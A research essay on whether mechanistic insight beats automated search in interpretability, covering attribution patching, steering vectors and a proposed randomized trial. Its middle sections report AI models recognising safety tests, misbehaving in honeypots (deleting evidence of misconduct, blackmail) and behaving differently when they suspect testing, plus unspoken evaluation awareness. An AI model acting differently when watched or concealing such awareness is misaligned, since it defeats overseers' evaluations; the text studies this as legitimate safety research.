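The first prompt might ask which country Barcelona is in, and the second might ask the same about Beijing. Testing each component requires a separate run of the model. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test. At a thousand runs per second, testing them all would take a month for one pair of prompts.

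Attribution patching, or AtP, replaces these runs with an estimate:

$$\hat{I}(n) = \left(n_{\text{second}} - n_{\text{first}}\right)^{\top}\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}.$$

The gradient on the right gives the effect of a tiny change in the activation, and the formula assumes that a large change has a proportional effect. Two ordinary runs and one backward pass to compute the gradients are enough to estimate every component's effect.

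In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) compared these estimates with exact patching on models of up to 12 billion parameters and found two kinds of important component that AtP tends to miss.

The first kind affects attention weights, the numbers between 0 and 1 that determine how much one token draws on another. The model computes these weights from vectors that include keys, and changing a single key moves the weight along an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends. If the input to this curve falls from 6 to −2, the weight drops from 0.998 to 0.119, a change of −0.88. But the slope at 6 is only 0.0025, so AtP predicts a change of −8 × 0.0025 = −0.02. It underestimates the effect more than fortyfold because the weight is saturated, which means it starts on a flat part of the curve.

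The repair is to calculate the new attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for what happens afterwards:

$$\hat{I}_{\text{fixed}}(n) = \left(\text{attn}_{\text{replaced}} - \text{attn}_{\text{first}}\right)^{\top}\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial\,\text{attn}} .$$

Doing this for all the keys and queries together (queries are the vectors that the model compares with keys) takes less computing than two extra runs of the model.

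The second problem is cancellation. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and these effects can have opposite signs. Suppose they are 10 and −9, so the true total is 1. If AtP overestimates the size of the second effect by 10%, its estimate of the total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, and an important component looks negligible.

To repair this, Kramár and colleagues recompute the estimate once for each of the model's $L$ layers, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. They then combine the sizes of the results:

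$$\hat{c}(n) = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left|\hat{I}_{\ell}(n)\right| .$$

Suppose the model has 36 layers and the indirect effect in the example passes through only one of them. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 10, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other 34 gives 0.1. The combined estimate is (10 + 3.4) / 35 ≈ 0.38. This is still too low, but it is nearly four times the original estimate and may be high enough for the component to be selected for exact testing.

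### What the repairs gained

Kramár and colleagues compared the methods by how many model runs each needed to find the most important components and confirm them by exact patching. Plain AtP clearly beat all the alternatives that don't use gradients, and adding both repairs improved it further on single pairs of prompts. For attention components in the Barcelona example, the first repair produced most of the improvement.

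The second repair recovered the most important neurons that AtP had missed, though cancellation may not explain every case. Of the three neurons that improved most, two had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, which is consistent with cancellation, but the third had no direct effect. The repair takes up to $L$ extra backward passes, and it helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because a cancellation on one prompt often doesn't occur on another. Kramár and colleagues recommend plain AtP for neurons in that setting.

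Exhaustive patching measures the quantity that AtP estimates, so no repair to AtP could find a component that exhaustive patching would miss. The insight can therefore be credited only with saving compute, though it saves a great deal. Kramár and colleagues also compared the repaired method with more efficient searches. One patches components in blocks and then examines the most influential blocks first, and another patches random subsets and calculates each component's average contribution. The researchers tuned the settings of these searches and counted every run, so this comparison comes closer to matching compute budgets than most in the field, although it leaves out their own time.

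Exhaustive patching also helped produce the insight. The team recognised the two faults by comparing AtP's ranking with the true one, which they could get only by patching everything, so they had to use small models and short prompts. They could then apply the repairs where exhaustive patching takes too long.

A different search would look for better formulas instead of important components, and some good candidates already existed. Integrated gradients, a technique from 2017, averages the gradient at several points between two inputs instead of using the gradient at one end. In the attention example, averaging the slope at five evenly spaced points predicts a change of −0.89, and the true change is −0.88. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes a version of AtP that uses this idea to handle flat regions anywhere in the model, so its user doesn't need to know that the problem is in attention.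 A team in 2024 could have included this repair in its search without diagnosing the problem, although it requires several backward passes and the attention repair needs only one.

Other replacements are equally general. *RelP* (2025) replaces the gradients with coefficients from an older method of tracing a network's output back to its inputs. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) adds the next term of the approximation, which accounts for most of the error and takes one extra calculation with second derivatives. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) uses exact patching to correct the estimates. On GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the error, so a team can correct most of it by finding and measuring a few components, without knowing why the formula fails there.

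## What if there is no score to search on, or the model changes?

The searches described so far all had something to maximise, such as the share of answers an edit rewrote or the accuracy of a probe. A defender of mechanistic insight can reply that safety researchers often need a tool exactly where no trustworthy score exists. The argument has four premises:

1. A search chooses between settings by their scores, so it can't choose without one.
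2. The score must track what the user wants. Otherwise the search keeps settings that raise the score in some unwanted way.
3. For some tools, nobody has such a score at the time of choosing.
4. Someone who understands what a direction represents can choose it without a score.

If all four hold, no search could find some useful tools, whatever its budget. The first two are hard to dispute. For example, AlphaEvolve's server-crashing prompts scored well as jailbreaks but were useless. Whether the other two hold depends on the case. The best-known case is Anthropic's attempt to find out how a model would behave if it didn't suspect it was being tested.

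### A model that recognised its tests

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic tested it on 100 honeypots, which are invented scenarios that tempt a model to do something wrong. In one, the model could delete evidence of its own misconduct when no log would record the deletion. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) reports that the earlier Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots and Sonnet 4.5 in none. But more than 80% of the time, Sonnet 4.5's responses also included a remark that the situation looked like a test.

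Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Because of it, a misbehaviour rate of 0% could mean that the model is well behaved, or only that it behaves well when it suspects a test. Discarding the responses that mention a test wouldn't show which is true, because a model may recognise a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model because the model brought up being tested so often.

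Anthropic's researchers assembled 14 vectors that they suspected represented evaluation awareness. Four were differences between the activations for two short prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The other ten came from the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder. The researchers had found four of these ten, including one for fake or suspicious content, by looking for directions that were more active on the tests in the finished model than at an earlier stage of its training. They then subtracted one vector at a time, at every token position, and reran the tests.

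| Test | Mentions of testing, unsteered | Misbehaviour, unsteered | Misbehaviour, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the vector |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | At most a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In the honeypots, every vector made the model mention testing much less often. Most left misbehaviour at zero or raised it to between 1 and 5%, and the widely quoted figure of about 8% was the highest result. As a control, the researchers steered with ten random directions from the dictionary, scaled to the same length as the other dictionary directions. These reduced mentions of testing by less and produced no misbehaviour, which suggests that steering strongly in a random direction isn't enough to make Sonnet 4.5 misbehave.

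### Why the worst result is a bad target

One could imagine a search that tries thousands of vectors and keeps the one that produces the most misbehaviour. To see what is wrong with it, let $D$ be the rate at which the model would misbehave if it took the scenarios for real. Steering with a vector $v$ gives a measured rate of

$$M(v) = D + e(v).$$

The error $e(v)$ is negative if the vector leaves some of the awareness in place, and positive if it pushes the model towards misbehaviour in some other way. Since $D$ is the same for every vector, a search for the highest $M$ finds the vector with the highest $e$. The search would favour a vector that made the model more willing to do harm, and would return a high $M$ even for a model that would never misbehave in real use.

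The Google DeepMind team also argues, in its case for pragmatic interpretability, that researchers may tune a vector to suppress awareness but should leave the misbehaviour rate out of the tuning, because that rate is what they are trying to measure. The team raises the possibility that Sonnet 4.5 would never have misbehaved and that the vector carried some concept related to misalignment, but doubts that this happened.

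Luck adds to the bias. If all 14 vectors had a true rate of 5% and were tested independently on 100 prompts each, the highest result would average about 9%. The real vectors' true rates evidently differed, since a vector with a true rate of 5% would almost never score zero. But part of the gap between the top result and the rest is probably selection error.

The highest figure is easier to defend as a ceiling. Anthropic used it this way, arguing that even its most effective steering left Sonnet 4.5 no worse than Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1. The ceiling is valid only if at least one vector removed the awareness completely, which nobody could confirm. The researchers also adjusted the steering strengths by hand "to maximize observable effects" without garbling the text. If those effects included misbehaviour, some of the bias may have returned.

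### Would another score do?

The obvious substitute is how often the model mentions being tested, which a search could try to reduce to zero without measuring misbehaviour. But Google DeepMind notes that several vectors eliminated these mentions without leading the model to blackmail anyone in scenarios that tempt it to. A search using this score couldn't distinguish those vectors from the ones that changed behaviour. Some vectors may have removed the model's awareness of being tested, while others may only have stopped the model from mentioning it.

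The same problem came up with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Anthropic found that steering made the model mention testing less but hardly changed its misbehaviour. In *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Hua pointed out that Anthropic had steered only the middle layer and that some remarks about testing remained. He proposed a sweep over layers and strengths to remove them. A commenter objected that a vector could remove the remarks by making the model less inclined to say anything controversial, or less aware of what influences its decisions, while awareness of being tested still affected its behaviour. Hua answered that spoken and unspoken awareness should fall together if the vector comes from contrasting prompts rather than from examples of the model talking about tests. This is plausible, but it assumes something about what the vector represents, so a sweep that relies on it depends partly on insight.

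In many models, such a sweep would have little or nothing to reduce. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* surveyed open-weight models on scenarios that tempt them to misbehave and found that most hardly ever mentioned a test. The score may also become less useful as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, a recent Anthropic model, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

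A team could instead score each direction by how well it distinguishes test prompts from real ones. This needs labelled prompts but no misbehaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) does this at every layer, using a dataset that wasn't used to build the directions. But Billa's experiments showed that a layer where a probe detects a concept well can be a poor place to steer. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested a related score, how far apart a vector puts the two sets of examples, and found no correlation with how well the vector steers.

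The most direct solution is to build a model for which the right answer is known. Researchers use the term "model organism" for a model trained to have a particular trait. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* describes one that learned to add type hints, which are optional notes in Python code, during evaluation but not in real use. Type hints are harmless and easy to count, so a team can check whether a vector makes the model act as if it were deployed. The team could then sweep layers and strengths on this model and apply the best setting to other models.

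*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a similar model, whose output contains a marker more often when the prompt looks like a test. The marker served as a score for comparing steering methods and picking the best. None did as well as a line in the prompt saying that the scenario was not an evaluation, which brought the marker close to zero. So a trustworthy score can exist, at least for a stand-in. But no score on the stand-in can show whether the best setting for a trained habit is also the best for awareness that arose in ordinary training.

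Interpretability can also supply the score. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Anthropic now uses readings of the model's internals to score each audit transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or higher means that the awareness shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or higher, compared with 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5.

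A search could look for steering vectors that lower this internal score. The search would choose the vector, but the score would come from tools developed through interpretability. As is usual with such searches, it might also find a vector that lowers the score without reducing the awareness. A commenter under *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that every method of this kind has a limit, because optimising against a signal encourages whatever the signal fails to detect. The commenter expects deeper understanding to raise that limit, but no experiment yet supports this.

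### What took the place of the score?

Nobody reverse-engineered Sonnet 4.5 to find the vectors. For each of the four prompt pairs, someone wrote two English sentences with the right difference in meaning. Nanda said in his December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that ambitious reverse-engineering had been useless here. Anthropic's researchers wrote that they did not yet understand the mechanism behind the effect.

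The dictionary directions deserve a little more credit than Nanda gives them. In a second experiment, another AI model questioned Sonnet 4.5 over many turns, looking for bad behaviour. The dictionary direction for fake or suspicious content was one of at least two vectors that increased several kinds of concerning behaviour at once. Another came from the pair about fictional and real scenarios. The researchers also concentrated on evaluation awareness partly because such directions grew during training. Their other reason was that the model mentioned tests more and more often as training went on, which they could see without looking inside it.

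Mechanistic insight therefore has a fair claim to be the source of some of the vectors, but almost no claim to have been necessary for them. The directions also explained little of the model's ordinary behaviour. The researchers sampled 1,000 responses from an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 and checked whether the activity of the four directions that had grown in training could predict which responses contained misbehaviour. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the predictions were better than chance but weak.

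A vector also may not do what its prompts suggest. The UK AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's approach on GLM-5, an open-weight model, and included vectors unrelated to testing. Smith, in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, reports that one of these, made from sentences about placing a book on the top or bottom shelf, changed the rate of blackmail about as much as a vector for evaluation awareness did. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail, while under steering towards the top shelf the model said it was in a test and did not blackmail anyone.

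This conflicts with Anthropic's control experiment, in which random directions caused no misbehaviour. The two experiments used different models and different controls. The institute built its controls from differences between sentences and steered at all layers at once. Its team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably revealed a real effect. But if a sentence about shelves can produce the same result, the meaning of a prompt pair is weak evidence about why its vector works.

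*Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) found a similar problem with vectors for opposed ethical views. In two of the three models, on two new sets of situations, the two vectors of a pair moved the scores for both views the same way or left them unchanged, so their labels would have been almost no help in choosing between them. Instructions in the prompt did favour the intended view.

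So the premise that nobody has a trustworthy score is better supported than the premise that understanding can replace one. The Sonnet 4.5 case clearly shows why a search on misbehaviour fails. It supports reverse-engineering much less, because the researchers replaced the score mostly with an educated guess about what a few sentences meant, followed by controls.

### A direction found while looking for something else

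What a direction's success can prove depends partly on the criterion researchers used to find it. Javier Ferrando and Oscar Obeso used sparse autoencoders to study why models invent facts, in a project that Nanda's team supervised. They came across some directions that were active when the model knew facts about the person or thing in the text, and others that were active when it didn't. Steering with these directions could make the model invent an answer when it would otherwise have said "I don't know", or say "I don't know" in reply to a simple question.

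Google DeepMind's researchers concede that many methods can find a vector that changes how often a model says "I don't know". They found this one informative because the process that led to it did not refer to refusing to answer.

Suppose one direction in a thousand has a strong effect on refusals. A search through 16,000 dictionary directions would find about 16 of these, so finding one would be no evidence of how the model decides when to answer. If somebody instead picked a single direction for its link to familiar names, it would have only a 0.1% chance of strongly affecting refusals by luck. If it does affect them strongly, recognising a name and deciding to answer are very likely connected inside the model.

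The first step was still a search through a dictionary for directions that respond to familiar names. The result was convincing because the search and the final test used different criteria. It is a good example of a mechanistic insight as defined here, since the finding was separate from the tool's score. But someone who only wanted a vector to make a model admit ignorance more often could have searched for that effect directly. The insight added evidence about how the model works, and perhaps about where the vector should fail. For instance, the vector would probably do little about false statements on subjects the model knows well.

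### When does understanding pay for itself?

Even with a good score, a setting may stop working when the model or the data change. Gao argues that people who understand a method will know when it is about to fail, and that argument applies here. But a team can run the sweep again. *Avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering* presents a tool for this that takes any model and concept, tests a grid of layers and strengths, and checks at each point whether the steering had an effect.

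Which is better depends on how often the team will need a new setting. If an insight costs $K$ to obtain and saves $s$ each time somebody uses it, it pays for itself after

$$N = \frac{K}{s}$$

uses. Suppose that understanding a mechanism takes 160 hours of work. If a sweep on each new model takes four hours and the insight cuts this to half an hour, then $s = 3.5$ and the insight pays off at the 46th model. If every point in the sweep is a training run, so that the sweep takes 80 hours and the insight cuts it to eight, then $s = 72$ and the insight pays off at the third.

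This assumes that the insight stays true. If it has a probability $q$ of carrying over from each model to the next, it will cover $1/(1-q)$ models on average, counting the first. With $q = 0.9$ that is ten models, which is more than enough for the longer sweep, but the shorter one would need a $q$ of about 0.98. The team also has to check that the insight still holds, and the time this takes must be subtracted from $s$. If the only way to check is to run the whole sweep, the insight saves no time.

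Gao's argument adds another term. Let $f$ be the probability that a newly swept tool fails in use without anyone noticing, $L$ the cost of such a failure, and $w$ the share of these failures that someone who understood the mechanism would have caught. The break-even point becomes

$$N = \frac{K}{s + fwL}.$$

With $f = 0.05$, $w = 0.5$ and a failure that takes 800 hours to fix, the extra term is 20 hours per model. Even with the quick sweep, the insight now makes up for the time it took by the seventh model instead of the 46th. For a tool that guards against serious harm, $L$ could be large enough to outweigh everything else in the formula. The weak point is $w$, because Gao gives good reasons to think it is above zero but doesn't estimate its size.

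### When nobody can repeat the sweep

A sweep can be repeated in a new situation only if there is something to score its results against, and the necessary labels may be missing. A company that moves its monitoring probe to a new model can reuse the old prompts, but a probe for the new model's own lies needs examples of those lies, and someone has to establish that they are lies.

Rare events make this worse. A team needs roughly 200 real cases to distinguish a probe that catches 90% of cases from one that catches 80%. If the event happens once in 100,000 conversations, the team needs about 20 million conversations to collect that many. It can write artificial cases instead, but then it is tuning the probe on one kind of data and using it on another.

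The remaining difficulty is that some models, such as Sonnet 4.5, behave differently when they are tested. Every score in a sweep comes from a test, so it measures how the model behaves when it may suspect that it is being tested. More labels or more computing would not fix this.

An insight from an older model is most valuable in these situations, but also hardest to check. The team has to assume that the new model works in the same way. They can test part of that assumption without examples of the rare behaviour, by checking whether the new model has the same direction and whether that direction responds to the same harmless prompts. These checks give some protection, but the vectors for ethical views show that a correctly labelled direction can still have the wrong effect.

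### Do settings and insights carry over?

Steering effects often change between models. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that steering several models towards test awareness made them carry out harmful tasks more often when the tasks were hypothetical. On tasks from real data, the effect depended on the model, and in Qwen3, steering towards unawareness doubled the rate of harmful compliance. A user who assumes the same steering direction will work in another case could get the opposite of the intended result.

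The effect can change within a single training run. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to the same kind of steering than the finished model, and it sometimes misbehaved more than Sonnet 4 in the honeypots. Steering had little effect on Opus 4.5's misbehaviour. Hua guesses that new training had made Opus 4.5 rely less on thinking about tests when deciding what to do, but the steering may instead have stopped removing the awareness. Without a trustworthy score, it is hard to tell whether the model has improved or the steering has stopped working. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that the internals of Claude Sonnet 5 largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

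A probe can keep working when the data changes. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) trained a probe on ordinary prompts and tested it on rewritten ones. The rewriting pushed the model's own answers below chance, but the probe's AUC stayed at 0.98 or higher. However, such success may depend on something superficial. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* repeats a warning that probes for evaluation awareness can respond to a prompt's format, such as the layout of a multiple-choice question. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* finds that what these directions track changes as models get larger. With a setting tuned on a small model, a probe could therefore track a different property in a large one, even if the labels were the same.

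How well a steering vector works seems to depend more on the behaviour being steered than on the wording of the training prompts. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of questions about a model's behaviour and personality. Seven ways of writing the training prompts gave vectors that pointed in noticeably different directions. The vectors worked about equally well and tended to succeed and fail on the same sets, so a sweep over the seven would have gained little.

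Braun also found that agreement in direction and clean separation, the two measurements that Robertson and Hundia and their colleagues used to choose layers, predict how reliable a vector will be. This is a modest version of the warning that Gao hopes for. It comes from simple geometry and doesn't require knowing how the model produces the behaviour.

The clearest test of whether an interpretable basis helps a tool hold up better comes from Google DeepMind, which predicted that probes built on sparse autoencoders would do so and found that they did not. The prediction was sensible, since an ordinary probe can use any pattern that happens to fit its training examples, while a probe built on a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns. The team mentions one counterexample, in which sparse autoencoders seemed better for detecting personal information, but even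 there they did worse on purely English data.

The failure counts against interpretable ingredients more than against knowledge of a mechanism, because a readable label on a dictionary direction doesn't explain how the model uses that direction. Tools more closely linked to a mechanism have a mixed record. Guo and colleagues' edits and Billa's lens scores carried over fairly well to new conditions, but Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness detector did badly on unfamiliar data, and circular probes for numbers failed on some models.

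A mathematician commenting on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* asked whether each mechanistic explanation might hold only for a small region of possible texts. If so, a team would have to recheck an insight whenever its data moved to a new region, as it already does with a setting found by a sweep.

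## What experiment could settle the question?

In nearly every case so far, the team with the insight could also have searched, so what it would have done without the insight remains a guess. A controlled trial would give an insight to some teams at random, withhold it from the others, and compare the tools they build. Nobody appears to have run such a trial for a probe or steering vector, but researchers have already tried out most of its parts.

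### Five arms

The Othello probes are a convenient example. Suppose it is 2022 again and many teams receive Othello-GPT, the same labelled games and the original linear probe for black, white and empty squares. Each team has to recover the colour of every disc using only linear probes, and succeeds if its held-out error is below 1%. The organisers randomly assign the teams to five arms, since otherwise the best teams might be the ones given the insight.

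| Arm | What the team may use |
|---|---|
| Default settings | The original probe at the usual layer, with no comparison of settings |
| Search alone | A list of settings, which the team may try and compare |
| Insight alone | A one-page note about the model, from which the team builds a single tool |
| Insight plus search | The note and the list, plus any settings that the note suggests |
| False insight plus search | The same, but with a plausible note that is wrong |

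The note should report the finding but not the fix. The finding might be that a neuron in layer 5 is active when the disc on D1 belongs to the opponent and the disc on E2 belongs to the player about to move. If the note also included the instruction to relabel the discs, the trial would only measure how much it helps teams to be given the fix.

All five arms have the same limits on compute, labelled games and working hours. Teams that are not allowed to compare settings will leave most of this unused, so the organisers should record what each team used. They should also run the trial at two budgets, say one day and ten days, because but-for credit can shrink to nothing as the search budget grows. Nanda's study took about 20 hours, so they could run the true-insight arms twice, once with the full budget and once with 20 hours deducted for the work behind the note. They should score every finished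 tool on data that no team has seen, or the arms that try the most settings will benefit from selection error.

The organisers know the fix, so they shouldn't write the list of settings themselves. Their decision to include or omit a split between odd and even moves would determine whether a search could find the fix. They could ask ten outside groups who haven't heard of the fix to list everything they would try, then give each searching team one of the ten lists at random. If three lists include the split, about 30% of the teams that only search have a chance of finding the fix. This would measure how many competent groups would have tried the split, which is otherwise a matter of opinion. It is too late to do this for Othello, because the fix is well known, but it would work for an insight that its discoverers have not yet made public.

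The table gives the success rates to expect in three situations.

| Arm | The insight was necessary | The insight only made success cheaper | The insight was irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | Low | Low | Low |
| Search alone | Low at both budgets | Low at one day, high at ten | Any rate |
| Insight alone | High | High | Low |
| Insight plus search | High at both budgets | High at both budgets | Same as search alone |
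| False insight plus search | Low at both budgets | About the same as search alone | Same as search alone |

The insight-alone arm can fail even when the insight is necessary. An insight might identify the right target but not the right layer, so a team would also need a sweep to benefit from it. Any evidence that the insight is necessary also applies only up to the largest budget the trial tests.

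### Why give some teams a false insight?

A note from a respected colleague can help a team even if its content is useless, because the team may look harder at its data, try stranger options or keep going for longer. Giving some teams a false note controls for this, much as a placebo does in a drug trial. If teams do equally well with true and false notes, the benefit came from receiving a note rather than from its information about the model.

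For Othello, a good false note would claim that the model represents the board differently in the first and second halves of the game. Like the true finding, this suggests dividing the moves into two groups and training a probe on each. But both halves contain moves by both players, so a linear probe for colour would face the same impossible task. Some teams might still think of other ways to divide the moves and try odd and even ones next. If they often did, the useful part of the true note would have been the hint to divide the data at all.

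The trial needs to compare the true note with both a false note and search alone, because a false note can send a team in the wrong direction. Suppose that 80% of teams succeed with the true note and 50% with the false one. If 50% succeed by search alone, the true note's content explains the gap. If 80% succeed by search alone, the true note didn't help, and the false note caused the whole gap by making teams do worse.

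The two notes should be equally long, specific and confident. To check this, the organisers can ask researchers who don't know the answer to guess which note is true. If they guess much better than chance, the organisers can rewrite the notes. Human participants should agree beforehand to receive a note that may be wrong, and the organisers should tell them afterwards whether it was.

### How many runs would it take?

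Suppose half the teams succeed by search alone and 80% succeed with the insight as well. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level, the standard formula for comparing two proportions gives

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2},$$

where $p_1 = 0.5$, $p_2 = 0.8$ and $\bar p$ is their average, 0.65. The number 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The result is 38.4, so each arm needs 39 runs and the whole trial needs 195 at each budget.

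Detecting a smaller difference takes far more runs, such as 388 per arm to distinguish 50% from 60%. If the organisers make three comparisons and keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%, they need about 52 runs per arm even for the original difference.

Finding no difference also wouldn't show that the insight has no effect. If 31 of 39 teams succeed in each arm, the 95% confidence interval for the difference still extends about 18 percentage points either way, so a trial of this size could easily miss a 15-point increase in the success rate.

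These runs would test only one insight. To learn about mechanistic insight in general, the organisers would need to test many, each in all five arms, so that easy and hard problems affect the arms equally.

This is hardly feasible with people. If each run took one person a week, 195 runs would take almost four years. Nobody could work on the same problem twice, because they would already know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes the same difficulties in a related experiment and adds that auditors differ in skill and that recruiting enough experts is nearly impossible.

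### Writing the prediction down first

A team that can't run a trial can still write down which layer, position or target its insight predicts before it runs any sweep. Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether making the prediction first should matter. A theory accommodates a result if someone built the theory to fit it, and otherwise predicts it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the debate from William Whewell, who thought successful predictions carry special weight, and John Stuart Mill, who thought they impress only the ignorant.

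Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, argue that whether predicting data supports a theory more than fitting known data depends on overfitting. Measurements contain noise, so a theory that fits them too closely partly fits the noise and will do worse on new data. They imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny Predictor forms her theory from the first part and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator sees all the data before she proposes hers. Penny can't have overfitted data she hadn't used, and her success is also evidence that she didn't overfit the first part, whereas Annie may have overfitted all of it.

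Statisticians can sometimes check for overfitting directly. Hitchcock and Sober use a score from the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which estimates how well a model $M$ will predict new data:

$$\log \Pr\bigl(\text{data} \mid L(M)\bigr) - k .$$

$L(M)$ is the version of the model that fits the data best, and $k$ is the number of adjustable parameters. An extra parameter improves the score only if it makes the data more than about 2.7 times as probable. Who predicted what no longer matters if we can compute this score for Penny's theory and Annie's, or if they propose the same theory.

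Anyone can measure how well a probe or steering vector performs on held-out data, so knowing that someone predicted its layer in advance tells us nothing more about how good it is. But the advance prediction is evidence for the explanation behind it. That explanation is usually written in prose, so nobody can count its adjustable parameters, and a researcher who has already seen the heat map can add a clause to account for every peak.

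John Maynard Keynes argued that the timing of a prediction does not in itself add support for a hypothesis. People who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and he thought any extra credibility comes entirely from that reason. He may have been right, but his point favors recording predictions here, because a mechanistic insight is supposed to supply such an independent reason, and a correct prediction is evidence that it did.

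A correct prediction is stronger evidence when it would have been harder to guess. With 32 layers, a random guess has about a 9% chance of landing within one layer of the best, and less than a one in a thousand chance of doing so on three models in a row. A colleague who knows only that middle layers often work well would beat random guessing, so the fair comparison is with that colleague's guess, also written down in advance. When Sinii and colleagues trained steering vectors for mathematics, 25 of 28 layers worked well, so correctly predicting a good layer would have provided almost no evidence.

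Billa's amended rule for choosing a layer with the logit lens excludes the final layer. It looks good partly because we have already seen where the original rule failed. If someone wrote down the amended rule today and then applied it to a new model, success there would be stronger evidence for the rule than its fit to the five families of prompts he tested.

A recorded prediction supports the claim that the setting came from the insight. If the prediction saves a sweep, it also supports the claim that the insight reduced the compute needed to succeed. It can't support the claim that the insight was necessary, because researchers usually check that layer 12 is the best by sweeping all the layers, and if the prediction is right, that sweep would lead them to layer 12 too.

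The prediction's date has to be trustworthy. In *State of the field*, Douglas and Magnus discuss a scientist who pretends to have predicted a result she already had. They quote a description of such lying as "a form of scientific dishonesty akin to fabricating experimental results". Posting the prediction to a public archive that records the date removes the temptation. The archive should also keep failed predictions, because one correct prediction is weak evidence if the team posted ten and mentions only that one.

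### Replaying the discovery with AI agents

AI agents could make the five-arm trial affordable. Organisers can run hundreds of copies of the same agent, with equal skill and no memory of one another's attempts, and give the insight to only some of them.

The closest precedent comes from training speed. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed quality in the shortest time, and each record builds on the last. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, gave agents one record's code and asked them to match the next. They scored the share of the human improvement that an agent recovered,

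$$\text{FSR} = \frac{t_{\text{old}} - t_{\text{agent}}}{t_{\text{old}} - t_{\text{new}}} .$$

If the record fell from ten minutes to eight and an agent reached nine, the agent recovered half of the improvement. Some agents received no hints, while others received pseudocode for the change, a description in words, a short paper about it, or some combination. The experiment covered 19 records, six hint conditions, five search methods and four models, with three runs of each combination, for a total of 6,840 runs. Every search method had the same number of steps.

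Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the improvement on average. With pseudocode, OpenAI's o3-mini recovered about 40%, and with all three hints its best result was 46%. With a description in words, it recovered only 16 to 26%, depending on the search method. For these agents, most of the benefit came from instructions close to working code. A mechanistic insight is further from the fix than any of these hints, so the experiment is closer to testing the effect of giving agents the answer than the effect of giving them an insight.

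Some true hints hurt performance. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it tried to write complicated changes and introduced bugs. In one task, adding documentation for relevant software lowered both tested models' scores. Since a true insight can leave an agent worse off, there is good reason to keep the search-alone arm.

*FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could rediscover published findings about language models. Each of the 30 main tasks gave the agent a research question, such as how accuracy depends on where the relevant document appears in a long prompt, but withheld the experimental design and the conclusion. The agents ran their own experiments, and a separate model compared their conclusions with the published ones claim by claim and computed an F1 score.

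The best agent averaged 46.7 out of 100. Agents scored up to 91.7 on the question about long prompts, where the experiment was straightforward, but did badly when an experiment needed a careful control. In a study of racial bias in medical predictions, the original researchers first removed every racial indicator from the patient notes and then put back a single label. All the agents skipped the first step, and none scored above 34.2. Results also varied a lot between runs of the same agent on the same task, which is another reason to plan for dozens of runs per arm.

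Both experiments used 2025 models, and agents have improved a great deal since. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* (2026) reports 58% for analysis. Part of the rise may come from researchers changing which tasks they delegate. Such agents can easily sweep a probe's layers and positions, so the search-alone arm would now be a serious competitor.

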